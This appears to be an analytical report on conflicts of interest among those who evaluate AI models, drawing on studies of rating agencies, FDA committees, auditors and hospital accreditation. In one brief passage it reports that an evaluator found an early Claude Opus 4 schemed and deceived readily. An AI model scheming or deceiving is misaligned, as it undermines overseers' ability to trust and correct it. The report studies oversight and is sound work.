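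The forum's test is the better one for a company like Accenture. A giant consultancy could always survive without the developer, so it would pass a test of dependence, but its sales interests could still tempt it to play down bad results. If Faculty found that Claude sometimes leaks confidential data, Accenture would have to publish, or at least pass on, a finding that could put off the banks and hospitals to which its own sales staff were offering Claude. Faculty's former chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer under the takeover, so someone close to the evaluators now has a senior role in the wider business.

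#### The criticism and the replies

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) focused on a different weakness, which is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic had raised this problem itself, saying that it was paying because pooled or government funding, which would be better, was not yet available. That answer is candid, and it is a reasonable defence of the fee, since someone has to pay the first evaluators. The business group needs a separate defence, because Accenture would be just as keen to sell Claude if a government grant paid for Faculty's work.

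Anthropic's case for choosing Accenture is that the firm deploys AI in many industries, so it knows how businesses use it and will bring that knowledge to the tests. Accenture makes a similar claim to customers, promising them faster deployment with less risk. This argument has some merit, since a consultant who has watched Claude handle insurance claims may think of failures that a laboratory researcher would miss. But Accenture could share what it has learned with an evaluator that sells nothing, so the argument supports consulting Accenture more than making it the evaluator.

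Anthropic also said that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for safety, and it uses several, including METR and the non-profit SecureBio. Using several helps a good deal, because Accenture would find it awkward to miss a problem that METR reported. This check is incomplete, since evaluators may look at different things, and one that takes no money from a developer may still not be free to publish its findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

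Accenture could usefully supply testing staff if an evaluator with no other business with Anthropic chose the tests and checked a sample of the results. It would be a poor choice as the only outside judge of a particular risk. At a minimum, the Faculty staff who test Claude should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on selling Claude.

### Donors with money in AI

Most AI safety organisations are charities, so they avoid Accenture's problem, but many of their donors made money from AI or still have money invested in it.

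Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has had close ties to AI companies from early on. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was intended more to gain some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety than to relieve a shortage of funds.

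Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties when it published the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few foundations would have published that, but readers could only wonder whether someone without those ties would have made the same grant. Having people outside the household decide on the grant would have been a better safeguard than disclosure alone.

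The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board but gave Open Philanthropy no stake in OpenAI. Afterwards, the Amodeis left and co-founded Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky also married, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic's staff. Meanwhile Open Philanthropy had become a leading funder of the organisations that test AI models, including the research centre from which METR later separated. It therefore had family connections to Anthropic while funding many of the people who might evaluate both companies.

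Its largest donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gives to evaluators. Epoch AI lists a $600,000 donation from Tallinn in January 2025, alongside much larger grants from Coefficient Giving.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman used ties like these to challenge the AI Evaluator Forum's claim that its members are independent. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked whether people would trust a group that evaluates oil companies if its money came from a charity whose donors had made their fortunes in oil. He anticipated the objection that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and replied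 that public trust depends more on the structure than on anyone's intentions.

Bak-Coleman is right that a charitable vehicle only partly solves the problem. Donors can no longer spend the gains on themselves, but the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise. His oil comparison is less convincing because it assumes that donors want mild findings. Many of these donors fund evaluations because they think AI could be catastrophic, and a frightening report might confirm that belief even if it lowered the value of their shares. He also groups past jobs with current funding, although someone who left OpenAI years ago and kept no shares has a much weaker tie than an evaluator that needs next year's grant.

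Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1, the forum's own standard for evaluators, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This complaint is more practical, since rewriting a standard is far easier than finding new donors for a field.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator and member of the forum, already discloses more than most. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves and had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

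A third of income is a lot by the standard of the limits on auditors, but this money came from employees rather than their employer. If 50 people gave it, none of them could do much harm by stopping, but a donor who gave most of it could, and that person's opinion of Transluce's reports would matter a great deal. The number of donors and the size of the largest gift would therefore be more informative than the percentage.

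### Goodfire and the rival's money

Transluce's Anthropic donors create a second possible conflict of interest when it evaluates OpenAI, because people with Anthropic shares may gain from bad news about a competitor. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, is in a similar position. Anthropic reportedly put $1 million into Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its first embedded assessors, along with Transluce, METR and Apollo Research.

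If the report of the investment is right, Anthropic partly owns Goodfire, which is now working inside OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly, but the more serious risk is to confidentiality. An embedded assessor may learn how OpenAI trains its models, and that knowledge would be worth far more to Anthropic than its shares in Goodfire.

Neither danger is very great, because Anthropic's stake is small. Anthropic supplied 2% of the money in that round, so it owns an even smaller share of Goodfire, and Goodfire would ruin its prospects with every other developer if it passed on a secret. OpenAI was also well placed to refuse, but the public was not, so reports on OpenAI should mention the investment, and Anthropic should have no right to see Goodfire's unpublished work.

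Money from several rival companies could even be useful. An evaluator with equal support from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have little reason to favour any one of them, though it might hesitate to say that the whole industry was moving too fast.

### Ministries that test AI and invest in technology

Governments can pay for testing without taking money from developers, which is why Anthropic named them as a better source of funds. But some governments also own shares in technology companies through the same ministries that employ the testers.

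Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology houses both the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, partly by investing in them. In the United States, the Commerce Department oversees the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies the Commerce Department had already awarded.

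Neither investment creates much of a conflict now. Intel makes chips, not the models that the center tests, and one alarming report on a model would barely affect Intel's sales. The British unit mostly backs young companies, while the institute concentrates on the most capable models, which come from much larger developers. The British case could become serious if one of the unit's companies began developing such models. The same minister would then want the company to succeed while being responsible for the people who might have to say that its product was unsafe.

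The money at stake would belong to taxpayers, so no official would profit personally, but ministers like to be proved right about companies they have publicly backed. Moving the shares to another department, such as the finance ministry, would cost little and would be easiest before the testers have to judge a company the government owns shares in.

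## How far ties change what oversight bodies decide

Researchers have measured the effect of financial ties on decisions mostly in credit ratings and medicine, and have barely begun to measure it in AI. The effects they find are usually modest. Nobody can observe what the same decision-maker would have decided without the tie, so each study's result depends heavily on its comparison group.

### Shares in a rating agency

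Credit ratings allow an unusually good comparison, because two agencies often rate the same bond and sometimes only one of them has a tie to the borrower. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) uses this comparison to study Moody's, which became a listed company in October 2000. Over the following decade, its two largest shareholders, the investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. A company with a high rating pays less interest, so a generous rating from Moody's for one of these companies benefited the firms that owned its shares.

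The researchers collected 9,550 new bonds rated by both Moody's and its main rival, Standard and Poor's (S&P). Of these, 927 came from companies that had made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio for a year. After the researchers allowed for differences such as company size, debts and industry, Moody's was more generous than S&P on these 927 bonds by 0.467 of a notch. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+, so Moody's could have produced this average by raising nearly half of the bonds by one notch. A difference of this size saved the company about $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond of $325 million.

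Moody's favoured companies in which Berkshire and Davis had invested only after Moody's itself was listed, which makes it less likely that the two shareholders had simply chosen companies Moody's would have liked anyway. It also favoured companies more when the two held larger stakes in them, and it did not favour the companies of shareholders who owned a large part of Moody's only briefly. When Moody's and S&P made the same downgrade, Moody's made it about 71 days later than S&P if the company was an important holding of Moody's owners.

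The study's main weakness is that it could not directly test whether the bonds were riskier than their higher ratings implied, because none of the 927 bonds defaulted within two years. Kedia and colleagues instead used indirect measures, such as the price of insurance against default, and found no sign that Moody's knew more than S&P about these companies. The sample is also narrower than the number of bonds suggests, because only about 60 companies at a time counted as important holdings, all held by the same two owners.

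The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), reports only weak evidence that S&P favoured the owners of its parent company. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later analysis, estimated how the ratings of Berkshire's companies would have moved if Moody's had never been listed. It also found lasting inflation in those ratings, but it covers the same agency and owner, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

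Moody's told the Financial Times that any overlap in ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings, and that it kept its analysts well apart from its commercial side. Even if this separation works exactly as Moody's describes, it may not solve the problem, because Berkshire's large holdings are public and an analyst can know which companies matter to it without hearing so from a colleague. Kedia and colleagues suggested several ways the owners' interests might influence an analyst, but did not document anyone asking for a better rating.

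In April 2009 Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating two notches from the top grade (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). Another agency already had Berkshire under review, so Moody's was not the first to have doubts. Still, an agency that took orders from its largest shareholder would hardly have downgraded it. The evidence fits a slight bias towards the owners' companies much better than it fits obedience to them.

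### Fees from the companies that issue the bonds

A change in who paid S&P allowed a similar comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P made the switch, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared.

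A healthier economy can't explain S&P's higher ratings, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P became more generous only with bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which is what a conflict of interest would produce.

Another, innocent explanation is that companies may share more information with an agency they pay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looked at the same switch and found that the more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers were associated with higher later profits. Those agencies also became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. If better information explains the higher ratings, S&P's ratings before 1974 may have been too low.

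Both explanations could be partly right, since the same contract can give an agency better information and a reason to be lenient. Jiang and colleagues show fairly convincingly that the source of the money changed the ratings, but not that it made them worse. The same problem could easily arise with AI evaluators. If an evaluator's reports became milder after a developer started paying it and giving it deeper access, outsiders could not tell whether the payment or the access had caused the change. The cause would be much easier to identify if the developer gave equal access to evaluators it did not pay.

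### Votes and recommendations in medicine

Before deciding on a new drug, the FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examines 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. It compares members who had financial interests in the drug's maker with members who had no relevant ties.

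The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reported that FDA advisory committee members had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose product was under review. The chance rose to 63% for members with a financial interest in that company alone, and to 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members who owned part of the company but no part of a competitor were also more likely to vote in its favour, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

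The 84% figure probably overstates how far an advisory post changes anyone's mind. Companies choose advisers and prefer doctors who already think well of their drugs, so many of these members might have voted the same way if the company had never hired them.

Pham-Kanter's other well-known finding is that members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Compared with members without ties, the odds of a favourable vote were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the company and 1.16 times as high for members with mixed ties. A rough calculation from the published significance levels puts the difference between those two estimates at less than one standard error, so chance could have produced all of it. Mixed ties may well be safer, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that ties to competitors offset a tie to the company,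 or that an evaluator could protect itself by taking money from every company.

Other studies of the same kind of votes have reached different conclusions. A smaller study and one that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no significant link between ties and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and favourable votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. An expert's level of knowledge predicted votes better than financial ties did.

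Cooper and Riskind also examined what happened after Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts. The average expertise of the committees fell sharply, and votes for approval rose. Banning all ties in a small field could have the same effect, because the replacements may know less and be easier to impress. But experts can sell their shares without losing their expertise, so this result is not a reason to keep shareholders on a committee.

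Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on how financial ties relate to committee members' votes mixed. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. But speakers choose whether to attend, and a company's supporters are more likely to do so, so this is weak evidence that money changed their views.

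#### What the combined studies show

In Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) combined results from several kinds of medical advice. They calculated risk ratios, which compare how often documents by people with and without financial ties recommended a drug or device. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 in 100 documents by people without ties recommended it, a ratio of 1.26 would mean that 63 in 100 by people with ties did.

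| Type of advice | Documents compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The estimates for all four types point in the same direction, but each interval includes 1, so none shows an effect on its own. The combined interval excludes 1, but the researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance, and it mixes documents as different as editorials and guidelines. Fifteen of the 21 studies in the review may also have compared documents that differed in more than their conflicts of interest. For example, if the documents with conflicts happened to concern better drugs, their more favourable conclusions would be justified.

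The true effect could also be larger than 1.26. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites an earlier review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. If some of those authors were counted as having no ties, the two groups would look more alike than they are. Financial ties are associated with somewhat more favourable medical advice, but nobody knows exactly how much of the difference the money causes.

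Interests other than money may also matter. One study in the review looked at 12 guidelines on breast cancer and found that those with radiologist authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. The confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so this too could be chance. But radiologists carry out the screening, and an inventory that lists only payments from companies would miss that interest.

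### Why honest judges lean towards their clients

An analyst or doctor who judges in a company's favour may sincerely believe that judgement. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor.

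The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The client was hypothetical, and nobody earned anything by approving. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". But the effect was not large, and when the auditors had to value the disputed items themselves, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

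Moore and colleagues then tested whether people notice their own bias. Members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

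The form of payment made no significant difference to these private valuations. Advisers favoured their clients whether they earned a flat fee or their pay depended on the price. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across three payment schemes, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. In a third experiment, advisers who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than the rest.

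These were short exercises with small sums at stake, and a professional with a reputation to protect might be more careful. But if the results hold outside the laboratory, a flat fee will remove only one source of bias, because the evaluator still works for the developer. Asking evaluators to promise objectivity would not help much, since most would think they were already objective. A more promising remedy is to change whom they work for, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

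### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The most detailed AI study of this kind is about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classed the site as an evaluator that hides part of its process, and warned that developers could tune their models to the style and subjects its voters like.

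*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a developer could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10, and the study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that standard error, the best would score about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone. Two different versions of a larger model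 scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The paper's estimates of the usual gain are less reliable. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

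Arena is right that luck affects scores less as votes accumulate, but a version that its voters genuinely prefer will keep its advantage, whether or not it is more useful elsewhere. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is a reasonable service to developers, but it leaves readers of the leaderboard comparing Meta's best score from 27 attempts with what may be a small laboratory's only attempt.

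The two sides also disagree about favouritism. Singh and colleagues believed that Arena had told only some developers about private testing. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could use private testing and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Cohere also has models on the leaderboard, and eight of the paper's 13 authors work there, so the critics had a conflict of interest too, which they disclosed. Arena did not deny that developers could test many versions and publish only one. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's reply skipped over this cherry-picking.

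Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, Arena would also mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This addresses most of the effect of luck on scores, but readers still won't see the other versions' scores, which Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish.

#### The money came later

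In January 2026 Arena, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Sacra estimated in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that by June 2026, eight months after it began charging for its services, Arena was earning at a rate of $100 million a year.

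Arena was not yet charging those fees during the private testing of early 2025, so they can't explain it. More likely, the largest developers had some influence without paying because a leaderboard needs the leading models to attract visitors. The fees add a new conflict, because Arena now ranks its own customers. If any of its investors also own part of a developer, they are in much the same position as Berkshire was at Moody's.

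Outsiders could look for bias here as Jiang and colleagues did with bonds, by comparing how the models of Arena's customers ranked on Arena and on other leaderboards, before and after the paid service began. Arena could help by publishing a dated list of its customers.

### Biased judgements and capture

Capture is much harder to demonstrate than biased judgement. Carpenter and Moss's test requires showing both that decisions shifted away from the public interest and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the shift. None of the studies of ratings or medicine shows both.

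The evidence on Moody's comes fairly close to showing a shift in decisions, since the agency rated its owners' companies more generously after it was listed. But nobody has shown that Berkshire or Davis asked for this, and Moody's downgrade of Berkshire suggests that it could still act against its largest owner. Whether S&P's higher ratings harmed the public is disputed, because they may have been more accurate.

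A real bias in individual members can have little effect on a whole body, as with the FDA's committees. Raising a member's chance of voting favourably from 52% to 63% adds about one favourable vote for every nine such members. About 13% of the members at a typical meeting had a reported conflict. If all of them had exclusive ties to the company under review, the committee's average support would rise by one to two percentage points. That could decide a close vote, but most votes would end the same way. The same bias would have a far greater effect on a body with three decision-makers, or on one where a single lead evaluator writes the report.

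The Hydrolevel case has the clearest evidence of deliberate action, but M&M's officials corrupted a single interpretation of the boiler code. That does not show that industry had steadily distorted the whole code. The facts came out only through a lawsuit and a Senate hearing. Few oversight bodies face that much scrutiny, so capture may be more common than the proven cases suggest.

Chatbot Arena is the nearest AI example. The public wants a ranking that reflects the quality of the models, and selective publication shifted it in favour of developers who tested many versions. Those developers used the policy deliberately, but there is no evidence that they pressed Arena to adopt it. Singh and colleagues thought the problems might have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers. If they are right, this would be a mild case of what Carpenter and Moss call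 weak capture, because the leaderboard still provides useful information.

Mild bias could still do serious harm if it affected a whole profession. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) studied the American accounting scandals in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They used psychology to explain why individual auditors do not notice that they have compromised themselves, and a separate theory to explain why such conflicts are so widespread among large accounting firms. Better training might help individual auditors, but every firm would still depend on the clients it audits.

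The evidence therefore best supports the view that ties often bias judgements a little, while capture of a whole body is rarely shown. That small bias is enough to justify safeguards. A body can move a decision away from a shareholder without proof of capture, just as a court can replace a judge who owns shares in the defendant without proof of bribery.

### Whether AI evaluators serve the companies

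Some critics go further and claim that outside AI evaluators mainly serve the developers they test. Bak-Coleman comes close to this view in objecting to the field's shared donors and staff, as does Leicht in arguing that alarming findings can flatter a developer. The secrecy over OpenAI's role in FrontierMath supports the claim. So do Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, since an evaluator is of limited use to the public if the developer controls what the public sees.

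Evaluators have also reported findings unfavorable to developers. Epoch AI published its low FrontierMath score for o3 even though OpenAI had paid for the test. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so readily, and Anthropic included the advice in its report on the model.

The Epoch AI result is better evidence of independence than Apollo's warning. The warning could have made Anthropic look good in the way Leicht described, whereas a score of 10% instead of 25% would not help OpenAI sell its model. But the lower score came four months after OpenAI's announcement, when the company had already benefited from publicity about the higher one. The delay may have been unavoidable, because Epoch AI could not test the public version before OpenAI released it.

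These findings are enough to reject the claim that evaluators simply say what developers want, but they do not rule out a smaller bias. Moody's downgraded Berkshire and still seems to have favoured Berkshire's companies. An AI evaluator could likewise publish one damning report while giving a developer the benefit of the doubt in ten others. Published reports also do not show which tests an evaluator decided not to run.

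Too few AI evaluations are on record to show, by counting verdicts, whether ties change what evaluators decide. Researchers would need roughly 300 yes-or-no verdicts from evaluators with a tie and another 300 from evaluators without one to have a good chance of detecting a bias as large as the 11-point difference in FDA votes. The 2026 survey of developers' system cards found only about 166 outside evaluations of any kind, and many of them did not end in a yes-or-no verdict.

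Direct comparisons would need fewer cases. A funder could pay two evaluators, only one of them tied to the developer, to run the same tests on the same model and write their conclusions separately. Differences in the raw scores would probably reflect how each evaluator set up the tests. Differences in how they described similar scores would be better evidence of the tie's effect, because evaluators have the most room to be lenient when describing results.

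## Deciding which ties to ban, separate or allow

A body that has listed its ties can take each one through four questions, in this order:

1. Can it refuse the tie, or sell it?
2. If not, can another body make the judgement?
3. If not, can it keep the people who judge apart from the people and information on the commercial side?
4. If not, can the person with the interest withdraw from the decision?

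The remedies near the top of the list leave less to go wrong later. A standard setter has to sell its shares only once, and an outsider can check that it has done so, whereas a firewall has to hold every working day. Recusal works only if the person with the interest remembers it, declares it and leaves the room at every meeting where it matters.

Some ties are too small to need a remedy. Suppose an evaluator's employee has a $300,000 pension in a broad share fund, and one AI developer makes up 4% of the fund. The employee's interest in that developer is $12,000, and a 5% rise in the developer's share price would add $600 to the pension. Forcing the employee to change pensions would achieve very little.

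### What each remedy costs

Refusing or selling a tie is the only remedy that removes the temptation. It works best for shares that are easy to sell. The two lead evaluators in the invented example could sell their shares in developer A in a morning. Their employer's $4 million holding in a private start-up would be harder to sell. If the only buyer offered 30% less than it was worth, the employer would lose $1.2 million, or 6% of a year's income. An evaluator can tolerate that loss, because its reports are worthless if nobody trusts them. Other ties, such as a marriage or a past job, can't be sold, and an evaluator that refuses every fee may be unable to afford the work.

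A standard setter can keep its investment if it hands the judgement to another body, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could have kept its Vertex royalties this way. The handover causes some delay, and a second team has to learn the product. The other body must be free of the tie, which rules out a subsidiary. Two bodies that regularly judge each other's investments would both have a reason to be lenient, so a third party should choose the reviewer. In a field as small as AI evaluation, the reviewer may well depend on the same donors as the standard setter.

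A firewall suits a large organisation that can afford two sets of staff, offices and computer systems, but it often blocks the knowledge that justified the tie. If Accenture's evaluators could not talk to the consultants who install Claude, they could not learn from them how businesses use it. The organisation also still benefits from the tie, and a firewall can't hide what is already public, such as Berkshire Hathaway's largest holdings.

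Recusal is the least disruptive remedy, and it keeps an expert available for every other decision. It works well when one committee member has an occasional interest, but it doesn't address a stake held by the body itself. It also becomes impractical when interests are common. If each of nine members independently had an interest in one case out of five, the full committee could sit for only about 13% of cases. The remaining members may also want to please a colleague who will be back for the next item.

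### Rules already in force

Auditors, credit-rating agencies and inspection bodies have used all of these remedies for years. Inspection bodies check things such as lifts and pressure vessels, and the international standard for them, ISO/IEC 17020, used to sort them into three types. Type A bodies were independent of whatever they inspected. Type B bodies inspected only for the organisation they belonged to, and Type C bodies could also sell inspections to outsiders. The new edition, published on 27 March 2026, has only Type A and "Type non-A", a change that ISO (2026) describes as reducing ambiguity. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from Britain's national accreditor, UKAS, gives inspection bodies three years to move to the new edition, so the old labels will stay in use for some time.

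| Who the rule covers | What it forbids or requires | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating agencies in the EU | If an investor owns 10% of the agency and 10% of a company, the agency may not issue a new rating of that company. At 5% of each, it must disclose the link. | The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises agencies and can fine them. |
| Auditors of companies listed in the US | The firm and its audit team may own no shares in the client. The firm may not sell it services such as bookkeeping or valuation. The lead partner must step aside after five years. A team member must wait a year before taking a job overseeing the client's financial reporting. | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. |
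| The four largest audit firms in the UK | The audit practice has its own board and accounts, and audit partners' pay depends on audit work. | The Financial Reporting Council assesses each firm against principles it published in 2020. |
| Type A inspection bodies | They may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or competing ones. | A national accreditor assesses the body. |
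| Type non-A inspection bodies | They must separate inspection from their other work. The same person may not normally make or service an item and inspect it. | A national accreditor assesses the body. |

The EU's limits would miss many of the ties that mattered at Moody's. The study that found inflated ratings there measured how important a company was to Berkshire's portfolio, whereas the EU limits are based on how much of the company the investor owns. An investor with 15% of an agency and $4 billion in a company worth $100 billion owns 4% of that company, so neither limit applies. Adding a limit on the dollar value of the holding would close the gap. The EU sensibly exempts holdings through diversified funds, for the same reason that a pension rarely matters.

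The American cooling-off rule has an unusually effective penalty. If a former member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client too soon, the audit firm is no longer independent and loses the client, so it has a strong reason to enforce the rule on people who have already left. Changing the lead partner is more of a compromise. It prevents a decades-long friendship with the client, but the new partner starts out knowing much less about the business than its managers do.

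Britain's arrangement puts a firewall between a firm's audit and consulting businesses and separates their finances, so an audit partner should no longer earn more by helping to sell consulting. Both businesses still belong to one firm. A complete split is much harder to achieve. EY planned to separate most of its consulting business worldwide but dropped the plan in April 2023, after its US firm refused to go ahead.

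The new inspection standard is stricter than the old one in some respects. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditor of laboratories and inspection bodies, sets out the changes clause by clause. A Type A body may not share an owner with a company that makes the items it inspects, unless the owner cannot influence the result. That exception is generous, because it is far easier to show that two companies share an owner than that the owner has no influence. The standard also forbids pay that influences results at both types of body.

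The forbidden links listed in NATA's summary mostly concern who might control the inspection body. The list does not mention an inspection body owning a small share of a manufacturer, although the general ban on conflicting activities may cover it. The EU's rules for ship classification societies have a similar gap. Merging Types B and C also has a drawback, because a customer who sees "non-A" can no longer tell from the label whether the inspector works only for its parent or sells inspections to the public.

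### The Joint Commission's firewall

American hospitals must meet federal conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, will pay them. In 2003 more than 80% of hospitals met most of those conditions by getting accreditation from the Joint Commission. Since 1986 the Joint Commission has had a non-profit affiliate, Joint Commission Resources (JCR), that sells hospitals advice on how to meet the Commission's standards. A hospital could reasonably wonder whether buying the advice would help it get accredited.

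Congress took an interest after a study of the Joint Commission's accuracy. Adams reported in *Government report finds fault with Joint Commission* (2004) that state inspectors had found problems at 157 of 500 accredited hospitals, and that the Joint Commission had missed problems at 123 of the 157. The Joint Commission called the study misleading. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2006) cited the study and also quoted JCR, the Joint Commission's affiliate, which had described the Joint Commission's new inspection process as "a complete paradigm shift". Hospitals are likely to want advice about such a large change, so the Joint Commission can create work for JCR by changing its own standards.

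Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then examined how the two organisations kept apart. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) describes a firewall with many sensible rules:

- JCR did not tell the Joint Commission which hospitals were its clients, and inspectors could not ask.
- JCR's consultants had separate offices, telephones and computer systems. If inspectors arrived at a hospital, a consultant who was there had to leave at once.
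- JCR could not help a hospital challenge an accreditation decision or fix the faults that inspectors had found.
- Inspectors could not inspect a hospital they had advised in the previous three years, and consultants could not advise one they had inspected in that time.

The separation was much weaker at the top. The Joint Commission appointed JCR's directors and chief executive, could dismiss them, and approved the budget. Its board members held 7 of the 17 seats on JCR's board, and before 2003 they had held a majority, 7 of 13. The two organisations shared a compliance officer, and the Joint Commission's chief lawyer approved JCR's publications. JCR paid the Joint Commission a royalty of 4.75% to 9.5% on sales of the publications it produced under licence, and each year handed over any assets it did not need. The Joint Commission therefore gained when JCR did well, even if its inspectors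 did not know who JCR's clients were.

#### What GAO could not verify

The organisations' rules for 2004 and 2005 required the Joint Commission's lawyers to audit the firewall every year, but they never did. The Joint Commission decided its lawyers were not equipped for the task and hired a consulting firm in 2005. The firm found only minor breaches, such as a shared computer folder that JCR's publishing staff could open. But it would not certify that the firewall protected accreditation, because no standard existed for such a review.

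GAO interviewed 25 staff members, and none knew of a colleague suggesting that JCR's advice would influence accreditation. Six hospitals that had bought the advice said the same. These hospitals had volunteered after JCR emailed an invitation to a sample of about 80 clients. GAO warned that its staff interviews could not establish whether anyone had breached the firewall, and it did not review the accreditation decisions.

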